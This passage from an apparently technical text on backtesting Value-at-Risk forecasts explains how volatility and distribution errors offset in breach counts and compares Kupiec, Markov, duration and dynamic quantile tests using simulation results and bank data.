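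The last column shows a more troubling case, in which the forecaster overstates volatility by 12%. This error cancels the multiplier's error at 99%, so the breach rate is 1% and Kupiec's test rejects the forecast no more often than it rejects a fully correct model. In the simulations of Kratz and colleagues, the test rejects the perfect volatility forecast in 33% of 1,000-day tests and 53% of 2,000-day tests. The longer test rejects it more often because it is better at detecting that the VaR is wrong, but it is no better at identifying the cause.

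### Evidence from market returns

Pafka and Kondor found nearly the same pattern in share prices. They calculated RiskMetrics VaR forecasts, which multiply EWMA volatility by a normal quantile, for the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones index from August 1996 to August 2000. Losses exceeded the 95% VaR on 4.7% of days and the 99% VaR on 1.4%. If returns followed a Student-t distribution with 7 degrees of freedom and the volatility forecast were perfect, the figures would be about 4.6% and 1.4%. RiskMetrics set its confidence level at 95%, and Pafka and Kondor conclude that the good reputation of its VaR came mainly from this choice.

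However, their data cannot show how much of the excess at 99% comes from the distribution. An EWMA forecast is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and these errors also fatten the tails of standardised returns. If returns are normal and the volatility forecast is 20% too low on half of the days and 20% too high on the other half, losses exceed the 99% VaR on 1.7% of days.

Garcia-Jorcano and Novales (2019), in *Volatility specifications versus probability distributions in VaR forecasting*, compared the two sources of error across 19 assets (share indices, individual shares, interest rates, commodities and exchange rates). For each asset, they combined four volatility models with seven distributions of standardised returns and forecast a one-day 99% VaR for each of 1,260 days from 2011 to 2015. A correct model would have about 13 breaches.

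The simplest volatility model was GARCH. The other three let bad news raise volatility more than good news of the same size. GJR-GARCH adds a term for negative surprises. APARCH also estimates which power of volatility the equation should describe, such as the standard deviation or the variance. FGARCH is a general family that contains the other models. Two of the distributions, the normal and the Student-t, are symmetric, and the other five allow one tail to be fatter than the other.

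Each row of the table shows the results for one distribution over 76 backtests, one for every pairing of the 19 assets with the four volatility models. The green zone is the Basel green zone, adjusted for the longer test to mean fewer than 20 breaches.

| Distribution | Median breaches | Backtests in green zone | Rejected by Kupiec's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 22 | 34% | 50 of 76 |
| Student-t | 16 | 72% | 23 of 76 |
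| Skewed Student-t | 15 | 95% | 6 of 76 |
| Skewed generalised error | 15 | 91% | 8 of 76 |
| Johnson SU | 14 | 99% | 3 of 76 |
| Skewed generalised t | 15 | 96% | 6 of 76 |
| Generalised hyperbolic skewed t | 10 | 92% | 21 of 76 |

The volatility models differed much less. The median was 15 breaches for GARCH and GJR-GARCH and 16 for APARCH and FGARCH. For each model, between 81% and 86% of backtests were in the green zone. Kupiec's test rejected 17% of all backtests for GARCH and 25% for APARCH, with the other models in between. Garcia-Jorcano and Novales conclude that the distribution matters more for VaR than the volatility model does. They prefer FGARCH and APARCH on other criteria, although GARCH had the fewest rejections in Kupiec's test.

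The conclusion is sound as advice on VaR, but it does not show that the four volatility forecasts were about equally good. A fatter-tailed distribution raises the VaR every day, so its whole effect appears in the breach count. A different volatility model raises the VaR on some days and lowers it on others, and much of its effect on the count cancels out. A breach count therefore detects differences between distributions better than it detects differences between volatility models.

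The result also depends on the models compared. All four volatility models are relatives of GARCH, while the distributions include the normal, whose tails are clearly too thin. Without the normal and the generalised hyperbolic distributions, the medians range only from 14 to 16. In most cases the researchers also estimated the distribution and the volatility equation together, so changing the distribution changed the volatility forecast as well as the multiplier.

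For a single asset, the choice of volatility model can change the breach count considerably. With the normal distribution, the Nasdaq 100 index had 30 breaches under GARCH but 22 under APARCH. Both models used the same multiplier, so the difference came from the volatility forecasts, apart from small differences in the forecast mean.

### Covariance forecasts for a currency portfolio

An earlier comparison also shows how strongly the assessment of a volatility forecast depends on the multiplier. Lopez and Walter (2000), in *Evaluating Covariance Matrix Forecasts in a Value-at-Risk Framework*, studied a portfolio of German marks and Japanese yen, valued in dollars, over 1,679 days from October 1990 to April 1997. The portfolio's volatility depends on how much each currency varies and how closely the two move together, and a covariance matrix contains both.

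They made ten forecasts of the portfolio's variance. Eight used covariance matrices, which came from simple averages, GARCH models, option prices or a mixture. The other two applied EWMA and GARCH directly to the portfolio's returns. They combined every forecast with four multipliers, which makes 40 VaR models. For the forecast from an EWMA covariance matrix, the breach rates were as follows:

| Distribution | Multiplier at 99% | 99% VaR | 95% VaR | 90% VaR | 75% VaR |
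|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.33 | 1.7% | 5.2% | 7.9% | 21.6% |
| Student-t, 13 degrees of freedom | 2.65 | 1.0% | 4.2% | 7.3% | 20.9% |
| Generalised t | 3.27 | 0.3% | 5.4% | 11.3% | 26.9% |
| Past standardised returns | 2.45 | 1.3% | 5.4% | 9.4% | 25.1% |

Every row uses the same volatility forecast. At the 99% level, it appears too low with the normal multiplier, about right with the Student-t and far too high with the generalised t. In the first row, it appears too low at 99% but too high at 90% and 75%, as in the Student-t example. This pattern was typical. With the normal multiplier, nine of the ten volatility forecasts had breach rates above 1% at the 99% level, and all ten had rates below target at 90% and 75%.

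The multiplier of 2.65 in the second row is the quantile of a Student-t distribution with a variance of 13/11 instead of one, so using it has the same effect as overstating volatility by about 9%. Scaling the distribution to a variance of one would reduce the multiplier to 2.44, almost the same as the 2.45 from past standardised returns. The scaling error improved the breach rate at 99% but made the rates at 95%, 90% and 75% worse, so someone who saw only the count at 99% would have had no reason to look for it.

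Lopez and Walter conclude that the breach rate depends mainly on the distribution and only secondarily on the covariance forecast. Again, this is partly because their multipliers at 99% differ by as much as 40%. The choice of volatility forecast still mattered, since with the normal multiplier the breach rate at 99% ranged from 0.95% to 1.85% across forecasts.

They also judged the variance forecasts directly, by comparing them with squared returns. Forecasts from option prices had the smallest mean squared error but did poorly in the VaR tests as a whole. A ranking by breaches can therefore differ from a ranking by accuracy.

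Researchers comparing volatility forecasts sometimes hold the multiplier constant, so that any difference between two VaR forecasts comes from the volatility forecasts. Fuertes and Olmo (2012), in *The Role of High-Frequency Prices, Long Memory and Jumps*, did this for 14 US shares, using the normal multiplier for most of their analysis. But the volatility forecast with the best breach rate is the one that best compensates for any error in the multiplier. In the Student-t example, that would be the forecast that is 12% too high.

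They found that a VaR forecast should allow for rare large price jumps, either by using a volatility measure that includes the jumps or by taking the multiplier from a fat-tailed distribution. The volatility measure and the multiplier can therefore substitute for each other, and a good breach rate does not show which method the forecaster used.

*Validating Backtests of Risk Measures* (Cotter and Zhong, 2007) used simulations and data on three futures contracts to compare several kinds of backtest, including some that assess the whole forecast distribution. In all of them, the choice of distribution affected the results more than the choice of volatility model did, so the effect is not limited to breach counts. That makes it even more important to check the volatility forecast separately.

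### Separating volatility errors from distribution errors

The most direct check is to divide each return by its forecast volatility and compare the variance of these standardised returns over the test period with one. This check doesn't use the multiplier that converts volatility into VaR. If the volatility forecast is right, standardised returns have a variance of one, whatever the shape of their distribution. If the forecast is always 10% too low, every standardised return is too large by a factor of 1/0.9, and the variance is 1/0.81 = 1.23.

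This check is much more powerful than a breach count because it uses every day's return. With 250 days of normally distributed returns, a two-sided test at the 5% level has about a 67% chance of detecting a volatility forecast that is 10% too low. In Campbell's simulations, Kupiec's test of the 99% VaR detected an error of this size only 19.4% of the time.

Fat tails make the variance of returns divided by their forecast volatility a weaker check on the forecast, because a few extreme returns can change it a lot. With a correct forecast, the standard error of this variance over 250 days is about 0.09 for normal returns and 0.18 for Student-t returns with 5 degrees of freedom. The variance is also an average, so forecasts that are too high in calm markets and too low in turbulent ones can still give a value near one.

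Comparing breach counts at several confidence levels provides a second check. If returns are normal and only the volatility forecast is wrong, the counts at every level imply the same percentage error in the forecast, apart from chance. In the Student-t example, the forecast appears 10% too high at the 90% level but 10% too low at the 99.5% level, so no single change to it could correct the counts at every level.

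Kratz and colleagues measured how much the additional levels help. They used up to 64 levels between 97.5% and 100%. The table shows how often two tests rejected the normal multiplier in their Student-t example:

| Test days | One-sided test of the 99% VaR | Likelihood-ratio test at eight levels |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 18% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 43% | 62% |
| 2,000 | 67% | 90% |

One year is too short for either test. The choice of level also matters, because the normal and Student-t distributions have almost the same 97.5% quantile. A two-sided test using only the breach count at that level rejected the wrong distribution in about 5% to 7% of the simulations, hardly more often than it would reject a correct one.

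The analyst should keep the counts at different levels separate. *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (Gordy and McNeil, 2019) shows why, using the same example over 750 days. A test of the 99% count alone rejected the normal distribution 34% of the time. A test that added up the breaches at 95%, 99% and 99.5% rejected it only 11% of the time, because too few breaches at 95% offset too many at the higher levels. Pearson's test, which compares the count in each range with the count expected there, rejected it 56% of the time.

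Supervisors in the United States have the data for such tests. Since 2013, banks there have had to report, for each trading day, the probability that their forecast distribution gave to a result no higher than the actual one. A supervisor can use this figure to tell whether the day was a breach at any chosen VaR level.

Counting large gains as well as large losses helps find errors in the mean or in the symmetry of the distribution. If the volatility forecast is too low, too many returns fall beyond the limits on both sides. A mean forecast that is too high by a tenth of a standard deviation raises the share of losses beyond the 99% limit to 1.3% and lowers the share of gains beyond the matching upper limit to 0.8%. Skewed returns also make the two counts differ. Garcia-Jorcano and Novales, who tested only losses, warn that results for the two tails may differ considerably when the distribution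 is asymmetric.

### Filtered historical simulation

Instead of testing an assumed distribution, the forecaster can take the multiplier from the data. This method, filtered historical simulation, combines a volatility model with historical simulation. For a one-day VaR the forecaster

1. divides each past return, less its forecast mean, by the volatility forecast for that day;
2. finds the value that the lowest 1% of these standardised returns fall below;
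3. multiplies its size by the volatility forecast for tomorrow and subtracts the forecast mean.

Engle's VaR of $39,996 for March 2000 used an empirical multiplier of this kind, as did the last row of Lopez and Walter's results above. With the empirical multiplier, Kupiec's test at the 5% significance level rejected only one of Lopez and Walter's ten volatility forecasts for 99% VaR, one for 95% VaR and three for 90% VaR. With the normal multiplier, it rejected nine of the ten for 90% VaR.

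With 500 standardised returns from a normal distribution, an empirical 99% multiplier has a standard error of about 0.17, or 7% of its value, and fat tails make it less precise. *Estimation of tail risk measures in finance* (2024) describes a variant by McNeil and Frey that depends less on a handful of extreme days. It fits a GARCH model without assuming a particular distribution, then fits a curve from extreme value theory, the statistics of very large and very small observations, to the tail of the standardised returns.

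Filtered historical simulation also changes what the breach count tests, because a constant error in the level of volatility cancels out. If the volatility forecast is always 10% too low, past standardised returns are about 11% too large, and so is the multiplier taken from them. Multiplying the forecast by the multiplier then gives the right VaR. The test can detect only errors that change over time or a change in the distribution. The errors cancel only if the forecaster uses the same volatility model to standardise past returns and to make the current forecast. Lopez and Walter took the multiplier from the EWMA forecasts and applied it to all ten, so an error in the level of the other nine could still affect the breaches.

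For longer horizons, the forecaster draws past standardised returns at random, feeds them through the volatility model day by day and repeats this many times. Garcia-Jorcano and Novales simulated 5,000 such ten-day returns for each VaR forecast for the Nasdaq 100. With the same 28 models as before, the ten-day 99% VaR had between 4 and 12 breaches, against an expected 13, and 18 models had exactly 7. The distribution assumed when fitting the model now made little difference, since the simulation did not use it to generate returns. All the models overstated the risk, but successive ten-day returns overlap, so these counts are less informative than counts from the same number of one-day returns.

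### When only the quantile matters

A risk manager could reply that a bank needs only the product k̂σ̂, because it sets its limits and capital by the VaR, and errors in k̂ and σ̂ do no harm there if they cancel. Gordy and McNeil agree to the extent that the number of breaches contains all the relevant information for a regulator who wants to validate the average breach rate of the VaR at a single level. An analyst can also score quantile forecasts with the quantile loss, which ignores how the forecaster arrived at them.

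Some evidence supports this view. Of Lopez and Walter's 40 models, the one with the lowest average capital requirement combined an EWMA forecast of the portfolio's variance with the normal multiplier. None of the 40 reached the red zone in any 250-day period. Lopez and Walter cite Lucas, who found that simple models of this kind gave more accurate VaRs than sophisticated ones and attributed this to offsetting errors in the variance and the multiplier.

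The reply is convincing only at the level where the errors cancel. With Student-t returns and volatility overstated by 12%, the 99% VaR is right, but losses exceed the 95% VaR on 3.2% of days. The 97.5% expected shortfall, which now determines banks' capital, is about 4% too low. A forecaster who overstated volatility just enough to correct the 99% VaR would still understate expected shortfall by about 10% for a more skewed and fat-tailed distribution that Kratz and colleagues also studied.

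Cancelling errors can also make an improved volatility forecast look worse in a backtest. If the forecaster in the Student-t example corrects the volatility forecast but leaves the multiplier alone, the breach rate of the 99% VaR rises from 1% to 1.5%. The corrected forecast would still be better for other purposes, such as pricing options or deciding how large a position to take.

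## When breaches come in clusters

The timing of breaches can reveal errors that the total number doesn't. In a more extreme version of the earlier example with two levels of volatility, returns are normal with a mean of zero, and volatility is 1% on the calm half of days and 2% on the turbulent half. A forecaster who knows only this long-run mixture sets the VaR at 4.11% every day. Losses exceed it on 2% of turbulent days but on only about one calm day in 50,000, so the overall breach rate is 1%.

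The correct VaR would be 2.33% on calm days and 4.65% on turbulent ones, so the constant VaR is 77% too high half the time and 12% too low the other half. As long as the test period contains equal numbers of calm and turbulent days, Kupiec's test rejects this VaR about as rarely as a correct one. But if turbulence lasts for months, all the breaches come in those months, as in the 2007–2009 crisis, and a bank may face a second large loss before it has recovered from the first.

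Engle and Manganelli (2004), in *CAViaR*, describe an even worse forecaster, who ignores the market. On a random 1% of days, this forecaster sets the VaR at, say, −50%, so that the day counts as a breach unless the portfolio gains at least 50%. On all other days the VaR is +50%, which almost no loss exceeds. The breach rate is 1%, and the breaches don't cluster because the days are random.

### Conditional coverage

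Both forecasters achieve unconditional coverage, which means that breaches occur at rate p on average. Neither achieves conditional coverage, which requires

P(breach on day t + 1 | everything known on day t) = p

for every day t. If a VaR has this property, nothing known when the forecaster sets it can help predict whether a breach will follow. Any information that did help should have gone into the VaR.

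The definition depends on what the forecaster can know. If calm and turbulent days came in an unpredictable order, the constant VaR of 4.11% would be correct every day. It fails because volatility clusters, which makes tomorrow's volatility partly predictable. *Evaluating interval forecasts* (Christoffersen, 1998) criticised earlier work for testing only average coverage, as if volatility were constant, even where it clearly was not.

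### Christoffersen's Markov test

Christoffersen's test checks whether a breach today changes the probability of a breach tomorrow. The analyst sorts all pairs of consecutive days into four groups. Write n₀₀ for the number of pairs without a breach on either day, n₀₁ for those with a breach only on the second day, n₁₀ for those with a breach only on the first, and n₁₁ for those with a breach on both. The estimated probability of a breach is then

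π₀₁ = n₀₁/(n₀₀ + n₀₁) after a day without a breach, and

π₁₁ = n₁₁/(n₁₀ + n₁₁) after a day with one.

In a first-order Markov chain, tomorrow's probabilities depend only on today's state. The likelihood of the record, given the first day, is therefore

L(π₀₁, π₁₁) = (1 − π₀₁)ⁿ⁰⁰ π₀₁ⁿ⁰¹ (1 − π₁₁)ⁿ¹⁰ π₁₁ⁿ¹¹,

where the exponents are the four counts. If breaches are independent, both probabilities equal the overall breach rate π, and the likelihood simplifies to L(π, π). The test statistic for independence is

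LR(independence) = 2 ln[L(π₀₁, π₁₁)/L(π, π)].

The analyst rejects independence above 3.84, the same cut-off as in Kupiec's test.

This statistic ignores whether π is close to the target p. Kupiec's statistic tests exactly that, since it equals 2 ln[L(π, π)/L(p, p)]. When the analyst adds the two, the term L(π, π) cancels:

LR(conditional coverage) = LR(independence) + LR(Kupiec) = 2 ln[L(π₀₁, π₁₁)/L(p, p)].

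The sum tests both properties together. It has two degrees of freedom, and its cut-off at the 5% level is 5.99.

Take a record of 251 days, which gives 250 pairs. It contains six breaches of a 99% VaR, two of which came the day after another breach:

| | No breach tomorrow | Breach tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| No breach today | 240 | 4 |
| Breach today | 4 | 2 |

The estimated breach probability is 4/244 = 1.6% after a day without a breach and 2/6 = 33% after a breach, compared with 6/250 = 2.4% overall. These values give LR(independence) = 8.15. Kupiec's statistic for six breaches in 250 days is 3.56, just too low to reject the VaR. The sum of the two statistics is 11.71, almost twice its cut-off.

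The test checks only for dependence between one day and the next. Suppose instead that the six breaches fall on every second day of an eleven-day stretch. If six breaches were spread at random over the year, the chance that they all fell within eleven days would be about one in five million. But n₁₁ is zero and LR(independence) is only 0.30, so the test does not reject independence.

The constant VaR passes for a similar reason. When calm and turbulent periods are long, the probability of a breach on the day after a breach is about 2%, because the market is then almost certainly turbulent. Ten breaches in 1,000 days would therefore include an average of 0.2 consecutive pairs, compared with 0.1 if breaches were independent, and no test can reliably detect so small a difference.

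In *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, Clements and Taylor (2003) found the Markov test inappropriate when volatility follows a periodic pattern. They studied intraday returns on futures on the FTSE 100, a British share index, and considered a modified version of the test and a regression-based test instead.

### The dynamic quantile test

Engle and Manganelli's dynamic quantile test is also a regression, and it can use any information available when the forecaster set the VaR. The analyst subtracts p from the breach indicator to get a "hit" variable, which for a 99% VaR equals 0.99 on breach days and −0.01 on all others. The analyst then regresses this variable on a constant, its values on previous days, the day's VaR forecast, and anything else that might help explain it.

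Under conditional coverage, every coefficient should be zero. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains that if the coefficients on past information are zero, past breaches don't help predict new ones, and if the constant is also zero, the breach rate is right. The test statistic is the sum of the squared fitted values divided by p(1 − p). It approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each coefficient.

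The regression detects the random forecaster because it includes the VaR forecast. A breach always follows a VaR of −50% and never follows one of +50%, so the regression predicts breaches perfectly. With ten breaches in 1,000 days, the test statistic is 1,000, which is above the 5% cut-off of 12.6 for a regression on a constant, the VaR and four past hits.

Engle and Manganelli call this forecaster an extreme case of measurement error. Any noise in a VaR forecast has the same effect on a smaller scale, because breaches are more likely on days when the noise makes the VaR too low.

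The VaR forecast is no help in testing the constant VaR, because it never changes, so the analyst needs a measure of volatility, such as a GARCH forecast. If an indicator identified the turbulent days exactly, all ten breaches in 1,000 days would fall in the turbulent half, and a regression on a constant and this indicator would give a statistic of 10.1, against a cut-off of 5.99. Over 250 days the same breach rates would give only about 2.5, and a real measure of volatility would identify turbulent days less exactly. In *CAViaR* (1999), an earlier version of their paper, Engle and Manganelli also suggest an indicator for each calendar year, to check whether some years have too many breaches.

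They applied the test to 500 days of returns on General Motors, IBM and the S&P 500 share index, ending in April 1999. One of their VaR models raised the VaR after each breach and lowered it slightly on every other day. For the S&P 500, losses exceeded this model's 99% VaR on 1.2% of days, or six breaches against an expected five. The test still rejected the model, with a p-value of 0.0035. A GARCH-like model for General Motors also had six breaches, but its p-value was 0.93. Both p-values are rough because there were so few breaches.

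### Duration tests

Duration tests look at the number of days between one breach and the next. If each day has a breach probability of p, whatever happened before, the gap D follows a geometric distribution:

P(D = d) = (1 − p)ᵈ⁻¹ p.

For a 99% VaR, the gaps between breaches should average 100 days, with about 10% of them ten days or shorter and about 5% longer than 300 days. Clustering produces too many short gaps within clusters and too many long ones between clusters.

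An equivalent description uses the hazard rate, which is the probability of a breach on day d after the last one, given none in between. If the VaR is correct, the hazard rate is p for every d. If breaches cluster, it is high just after a breach and falls as d grows. *Backtesting Value-at-Risk* (Christoffersen and Pelletier, 2003) tests for this with the Weibull distribution, whose hazard rate is proportional to dᵇ⁻¹. If b is 1, the hazard rate is constant. If b is 0.5, a breach is ten times as likely on the first day after another breach as on the hundredth. The test estimates b and the general level of the hazard rate, and checks whether b differs from 1 and the level differs from p.

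The test period cuts off the waits before the first breach and after the last. For each of these, the likelihood uses the probability that a wait lasts at least as long as the part observed.

Because these tests use the length of each gap, they can detect the six breaches on alternate days, which the Markov test misses. Małecka also found that duration tests outperformed the Markov test in simulations based on a GARCH model. Haas, in *Improved duration-based backtesting of value-at-risk*, replaced the continuous Weibull distribution with a discrete version, since gaps are whole numbers of days. Candelon, Colletaz and colleagues, in *Backtesting value-at-risk*, compare certain averages of the gaps with the values that a geometric distribution implies.

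The next table shows which tests can catch the two forecasters. "No" means the test rejects the forecaster about as rarely as it rejects a correct model.

| Test | Constant VaR | Random VaR |
|---|---|---|
| Kupiec's test of the count | No | No |
| Markov test | Hardly ever | No |
| Duration test | In a long test, if calm and turbulent periods last for months | No |
| Dynamic quantile test with the VaR forecast | Hardly ever | Yes |
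| Dynamic quantile test with a measure of volatility | Yes, in a long enough test | Only if it also includes the VaR forecast |

Every test that uses only the sequence of breaches fails to detect the random forecaster, because its breaches follow the same pattern as a correct model's. *Evaluating Value-at-Risk models via Quantile Regression* (Gaglianone, Lima and colleagues, 2009) also uses the size of the returns. Its test estimates how the 1% quantile of returns changes with the VaR forecast and checks whether the two move one for one.

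### A comparison on bank data

*Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data* (Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier, 2009) compares these tests under realistic conditions. Its data are daily profits and losses for four trading desks at a large international bank, covering between 623 and 873 days from 2001 to 2004, and the bank's own 99% VaR forecasts from historical simulation.

To measure power, they fitted an asymmetric GARCH model with Student-t returns to each desk and simulated 10,000 histories from it. Like Argyropoulos and Panopoulou, they then forecast VaR by historical simulation with a 250-day window. These forecasts react too slowly to changes in volatility, so a good test should reject them.

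A test's size is how often it rejects a correct model, which should be 10% of the time at a nominal level of 10%. With the usual large-sample cut-offs, the tests were badly off for a 99% VaR over 250 days. When breaches really were independent with the right probability, a duration test based on the geometric distribution rejected 53% of correct models, while the Markov test rejected 5.0% and the dynamic quantile test 4.6%.

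They therefore used simulation instead of the cut-offs for the power comparison. If the model is correct, breaches are independent and have a known probability, so a computer can generate 9,999 breach records of the same length and calculate the statistic for each. The p-value is essentially the share of simulated statistics at least as large as the observed one, with ties broken at random. An analyst with a short record can use the same method.

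The following rejection rates are for a 99% VaR and 1,000 test days, at the 10% significance level. The Markov test is the combined version, and the dynamic quantile test uses a logit regression, which suits an outcome with only two values. The Ljung–Box test adds up the squared correlations between the breach indicator and its own values one to five days earlier.

| Test | Desk 1 | Desk 2 | Desk 3 | Desk 4 |
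|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kupiec | 2.5% | 7.0% | 1.1% | 8.5% |
| Markov | 16.8% | 17.3% | 3.6% | 20.2% |
| Duration, Weibull | 18.2% | 21.8% | 5.1% | 26.7% |
| Duration, geometric | 34.2% | 42.1% | 4.4% | 50.3% |
| Ljung–Box, five days | 51.9% | 36.1% | 14.6% | 41.9% |
| Dynamic quantile | 61.8% | 53.2% | 52.6% | 57.4% |

For the 99% VaR, the dynamic quantile test had the highest power for every desk and every test length from 250 to 1,500 days. Over 250 days its power was only 33% to 47%, so it missed the slow VaR more than half the time. For a 95% VaR, the geometric duration test had higher power on desks 2 and 4 in longer tests. Over 1,000 days its power was 78% on desk 2 and 84% on desk 4, compared with 70% and 73% for the dynamic quantile test.

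Only the dynamic quantile test worked on desk 3. Volatility clustered less there, so breaches clustered less too. But a quantile estimated from 250 returns is noisy, and the noise helps predict breaches, as Engle and Manganelli's argument implies. This is probably why the dynamic quantile test, the only one that includes the VaR forecast, did so much better than the others.

The ranking applies to one kind of error, in which the VaR is about right on average but reacts too slowly to changes in volatility. If the volatility forecast is always 20% too low, most of the evidence is in the number of breaches, and testing for clustering as well adds less.

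Berkowitz and his co-authors also applied eleven tests to the bank's actual forecasts, again at the 10% level:

| Desk | Days | Breaches | Expected | Tests that rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 873 | 9 | 9 | 0 of 11 |
| 2 | 811 | 5 | 8 | 1 of 11 |
| 3 | 623 | 1 | 6 | 6 of 9 |
| 4 | 623 | 4 | 6 | 2 of 11 |

They conclude that the VaR is inaccurate for three of the four desks. The evidence is strong only for desk 3, which had too few breaches rather than clustered ones. Eleven tests at the 10% level would on average produce about one rejection even for a correct VaR, so one or two rejections are weak evidence.

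Desk 1 passed all eleven tests and had exactly the expected number of breaches, but its VaR forecasts explained only 3.6% of the variation in the size of its daily profits and losses. In data simulated from the desk's GARCH model, the true VaR explained 8.1%, so the bank could probably have forecast this desk's volatility considerably better.

### Why historical simulation passes the count test

All four figures in the Kupiec row of the table of rejection rates are below 10%, which is odd because it means the test rejected the wrong VaR less often than it would reject a correct one. More data made this worse, with the rejection rate on desk 1 falling from 12.9% over 250 days to 2.3% over 1,500.

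In historical simulation, a loss that exceeds the VaR joins the largest losses in the window and usually raises the VaR. This makes further breaches less likely until that loss drops out 250 days later, so over several years the count stays closer to pT than it would if breaches were independent. Within a single year, however, clustering makes the count more variable. Gordy and McNeil point out that tests of unconditional coverage gain some power from such persistent dependence, although tests designed to detect it are better. On desks 2 and 4, Kupiec's test rejected about 21% of the time over 250 days.

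Escanciano and Pei (2012), in *Pitfalls in backtesting Historical Simulation VaR models*, proved that the count test is inconsistent for both historical simulation and filtered historical simulation. Its power does not approach 100% however long the test runs, and in large samples it can fall below the nominal level. These two methods are the most popular at commercial banks, so a good breach count is weak evidence that many of the VaR forecasts supervisors see are accurate.

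The Basel zones depend on the same count, so they have the same weakness. For three US shares, Escanciano and Pei found the resulting capital multipliers too low. They propose a weighted test with better power, and Berkowitz and his co-authors suggest that regulators use something like the dynamic quantile test.

### Clustering with only a few breaches

With a 99% VaR, a year of data contains very little information about clustering. Suppose a breach raises the probability of another the next day to 10%, ten times the target. In a year with three breaches, there is still about a 73% chance that none is followed directly by another.

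A single pair of breaches on consecutive days can be enough to reject independence. Three breaches in 250 days, two of them on consecutive days, give LR(independence) = 5.43, above the cut-off of 3.84. If the three breaches were spread at random, they would include such a pair about 2.4% of the time, so the rejection isn't unreasonable, but it depends on one day. Adding Kupiec's statistic of 0.09 gives a conditional coverage statistic of 5.53, below the cut-off of 5.99. The analyst therefore rejects independence but not conditional coverage, although conditional coverage includes independence.

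Desk 4 in the bank data is a similar case. The Ljung–Box test gave the strongest evidence against its VaR, with a statistic of 38.6 and a p-value of 0.009. A single pair of breaches two to five days apart would produce a statistic of about this size, so one such pair probably caused the rejection. If four breaches fell at random in 623 days, at least two would be within five days of each other about 9% of the time.

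Duration tests measure the gaps between breaches, so they need at least two breaches. A correct 99% VaR has fewer than two in 28.6% of years, and Berkowitz and his co-authors could calculate the geometric test in only 71% of their simulated one-year records. A lower confidence level also helps here by producing more breaches.

### Overlapping horizons

Breaches can also cluster when the model is correct, if the VaR covers more than one day and the forecaster updates it daily. The ten-day return that starts on Monday and the one that starts on Tuesday have nine days in common. A one-day crash affects ten successive ten-day returns and can make all of them breaches.

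If daily returns are independent and normal, two ten-day returns that start one day apart have a correlation of 0.9. After a breach of a correct 99% VaR, the next overlapping return is then also a breach about 54% of the time. With enough data, any test for independence will reject the model even though its VaR is correct. The breach count also becomes unreliable, because its standard deviation is about twice the binomial value. Seven breaches in 250 overlapping returns are therefore not unusual.

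Overlapping ten-day returns can make breaches cluster without violating conditional coverage, because the forecaster doesn't know the outcome of Monday's ten-day return when setting Tuesday's VaR. Conditional coverage requires only that information available when the VaR is set cannot help predict a breach. An analyst can therefore keep the overlapping returns in a dynamic quantile test by using as predictors only past breaches whose ten days had ended by then, and by calculating standard errors that allow for the overlap.

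The same problem arises at shorter horizons. Marchioro (2026), in *Backtesting Risk Measures for Digital Assets*, considers a risk system that updates its one-day VaR forecasts for crypto tokens every hour, so that successive returns share 23 of their 24 hours. Using only returns that don't overlap removes the dependence, but leaves few observations at longer horizons. A year contains 25 separate ten-day returns, so at 99% confidence it would take ten years to reach 2.5 expected breaches.

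## Too many breaches

For a 99% VaR, three breaches in 250 days is already more than expected, but a correct model has at least three in about 46% of years. Extra breaches are evidence that the model understates risk only if chance is an unlikely explanation, and even then several breaches may have one common cause.

### Bad luck and single clusters

A correct model has five or more breaches in 10.8% of years, but it has them in two successive years only about 1.2% of the time if breaches are independent. Two bad years in a row are therefore much stronger evidence against a model than one. When a supervisor watches many banks, the worst record in the group is weaker evidence than the same record at a bank chosen in advance. Among 34 banks with correct VaRs and independent breaches, at least one has seven or more breaches in about 37% of years.

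When one market event causes several breaches, a binomial test counts each as a separate piece of evidence, although together they are closer to one. Bank of America had seven breaches in the first quarter of 2020, when the pandemic reached the United States, and no more until the third quarter of 2021, according to *Bank of America, BNY Mellon incur VAR breaches* in the trade publication Risk.net. If seven breaches fell at random over four quarters, the chance of all seven being in the same quarter would be about 1 in 4,000. The cluster shows that the VaR was too low in that quarter, but it is poor evidence about the VaR in ordinary markets.

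The US unit of TD Group, by contrast, had eight breaches in twelve months, four in the last quarter and four in the nine months before, Risk.net reported in *Goldman, BBVA and TD Group incur VAR breaches in Q3*. A single event is less likely to explain breaches over so long a period.

### Causes and the patterns they leave

The Basle Committee's list of causes includes outright mistakes, sudden rises in volatility, and approximations, such as a model that omits a price spread or divides bonds into too few maturity groups. Markets may also have moved together differently than the model predicted. Each cause produces a different pattern of breaches, although the patterns overlap.

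If the volatility forecast is too low by a constant percentage, breaches are too frequent in calm and turbulent markets alike and don't cluster. One of the Committee's examples is a computer that divides by 250 instead of 225. In a variance calculation, that mistake makes volatility 5% too low and raises the breach rate to about 1.4%, an increase that a one-year test would rarely detect.

A forecast that adjusts too slowly produces breaches in clusters, typically a burst that thins out and is followed by a long gap. Suppose that returns are normal and volatility doubles from 1% to 2%, but the 99% VaR at first stays the same. Losses then exceed it on 12% of days. Once the VaR has risen halfway to its correct level, the rate falls to 4%. When volatility drops back to 1%, the VaR is too high and breaches almost stop.

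A model that assumes tails that are too thin produces too many breaches at 99% but often not at 95%, as in the earlier Student-t example. These breaches don't cluster, but they tend to be larger. The average loss on a breach day is about 15% above the 99% VaR if returns are normal, and about a third above it if they follow a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom.

In the third quarter of 2024, Goldman Sachs had a loss equal to 258% of its VaR, according to Risk.net's *Goldman chalks up highest VAR breach since pandemic*. With normal returns and a correct volatility forecast, that would be six standard deviations, which should happen about once in a billion days. With the Student-t distribution and a correct VaR, it should happen about once in 24 years. But if the true volatility that day was twice the forecast, the loss was only three standard deviations. A breach can be too large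 to plausibly be bad luck, but its size alone doesn't show whether the tails or the volatility forecast were wrong.

A risk missing from the model causes breaches whenever it materialises, even if the modelled markets are calm and the VaR is steady. If the missing risk is independent of the modelled risks and half as volatile as they are combined, total volatility is 12% higher than the model implies, and losses exceed the 99% VaR on 1.9% of days. If the missing risk's volatility then triples, the breach rate rises to nearly 10% while the VaR doesn't change. The Committee recommends separate backtests for parts of the trading portfolio, which can show which desk or model has such a problem.

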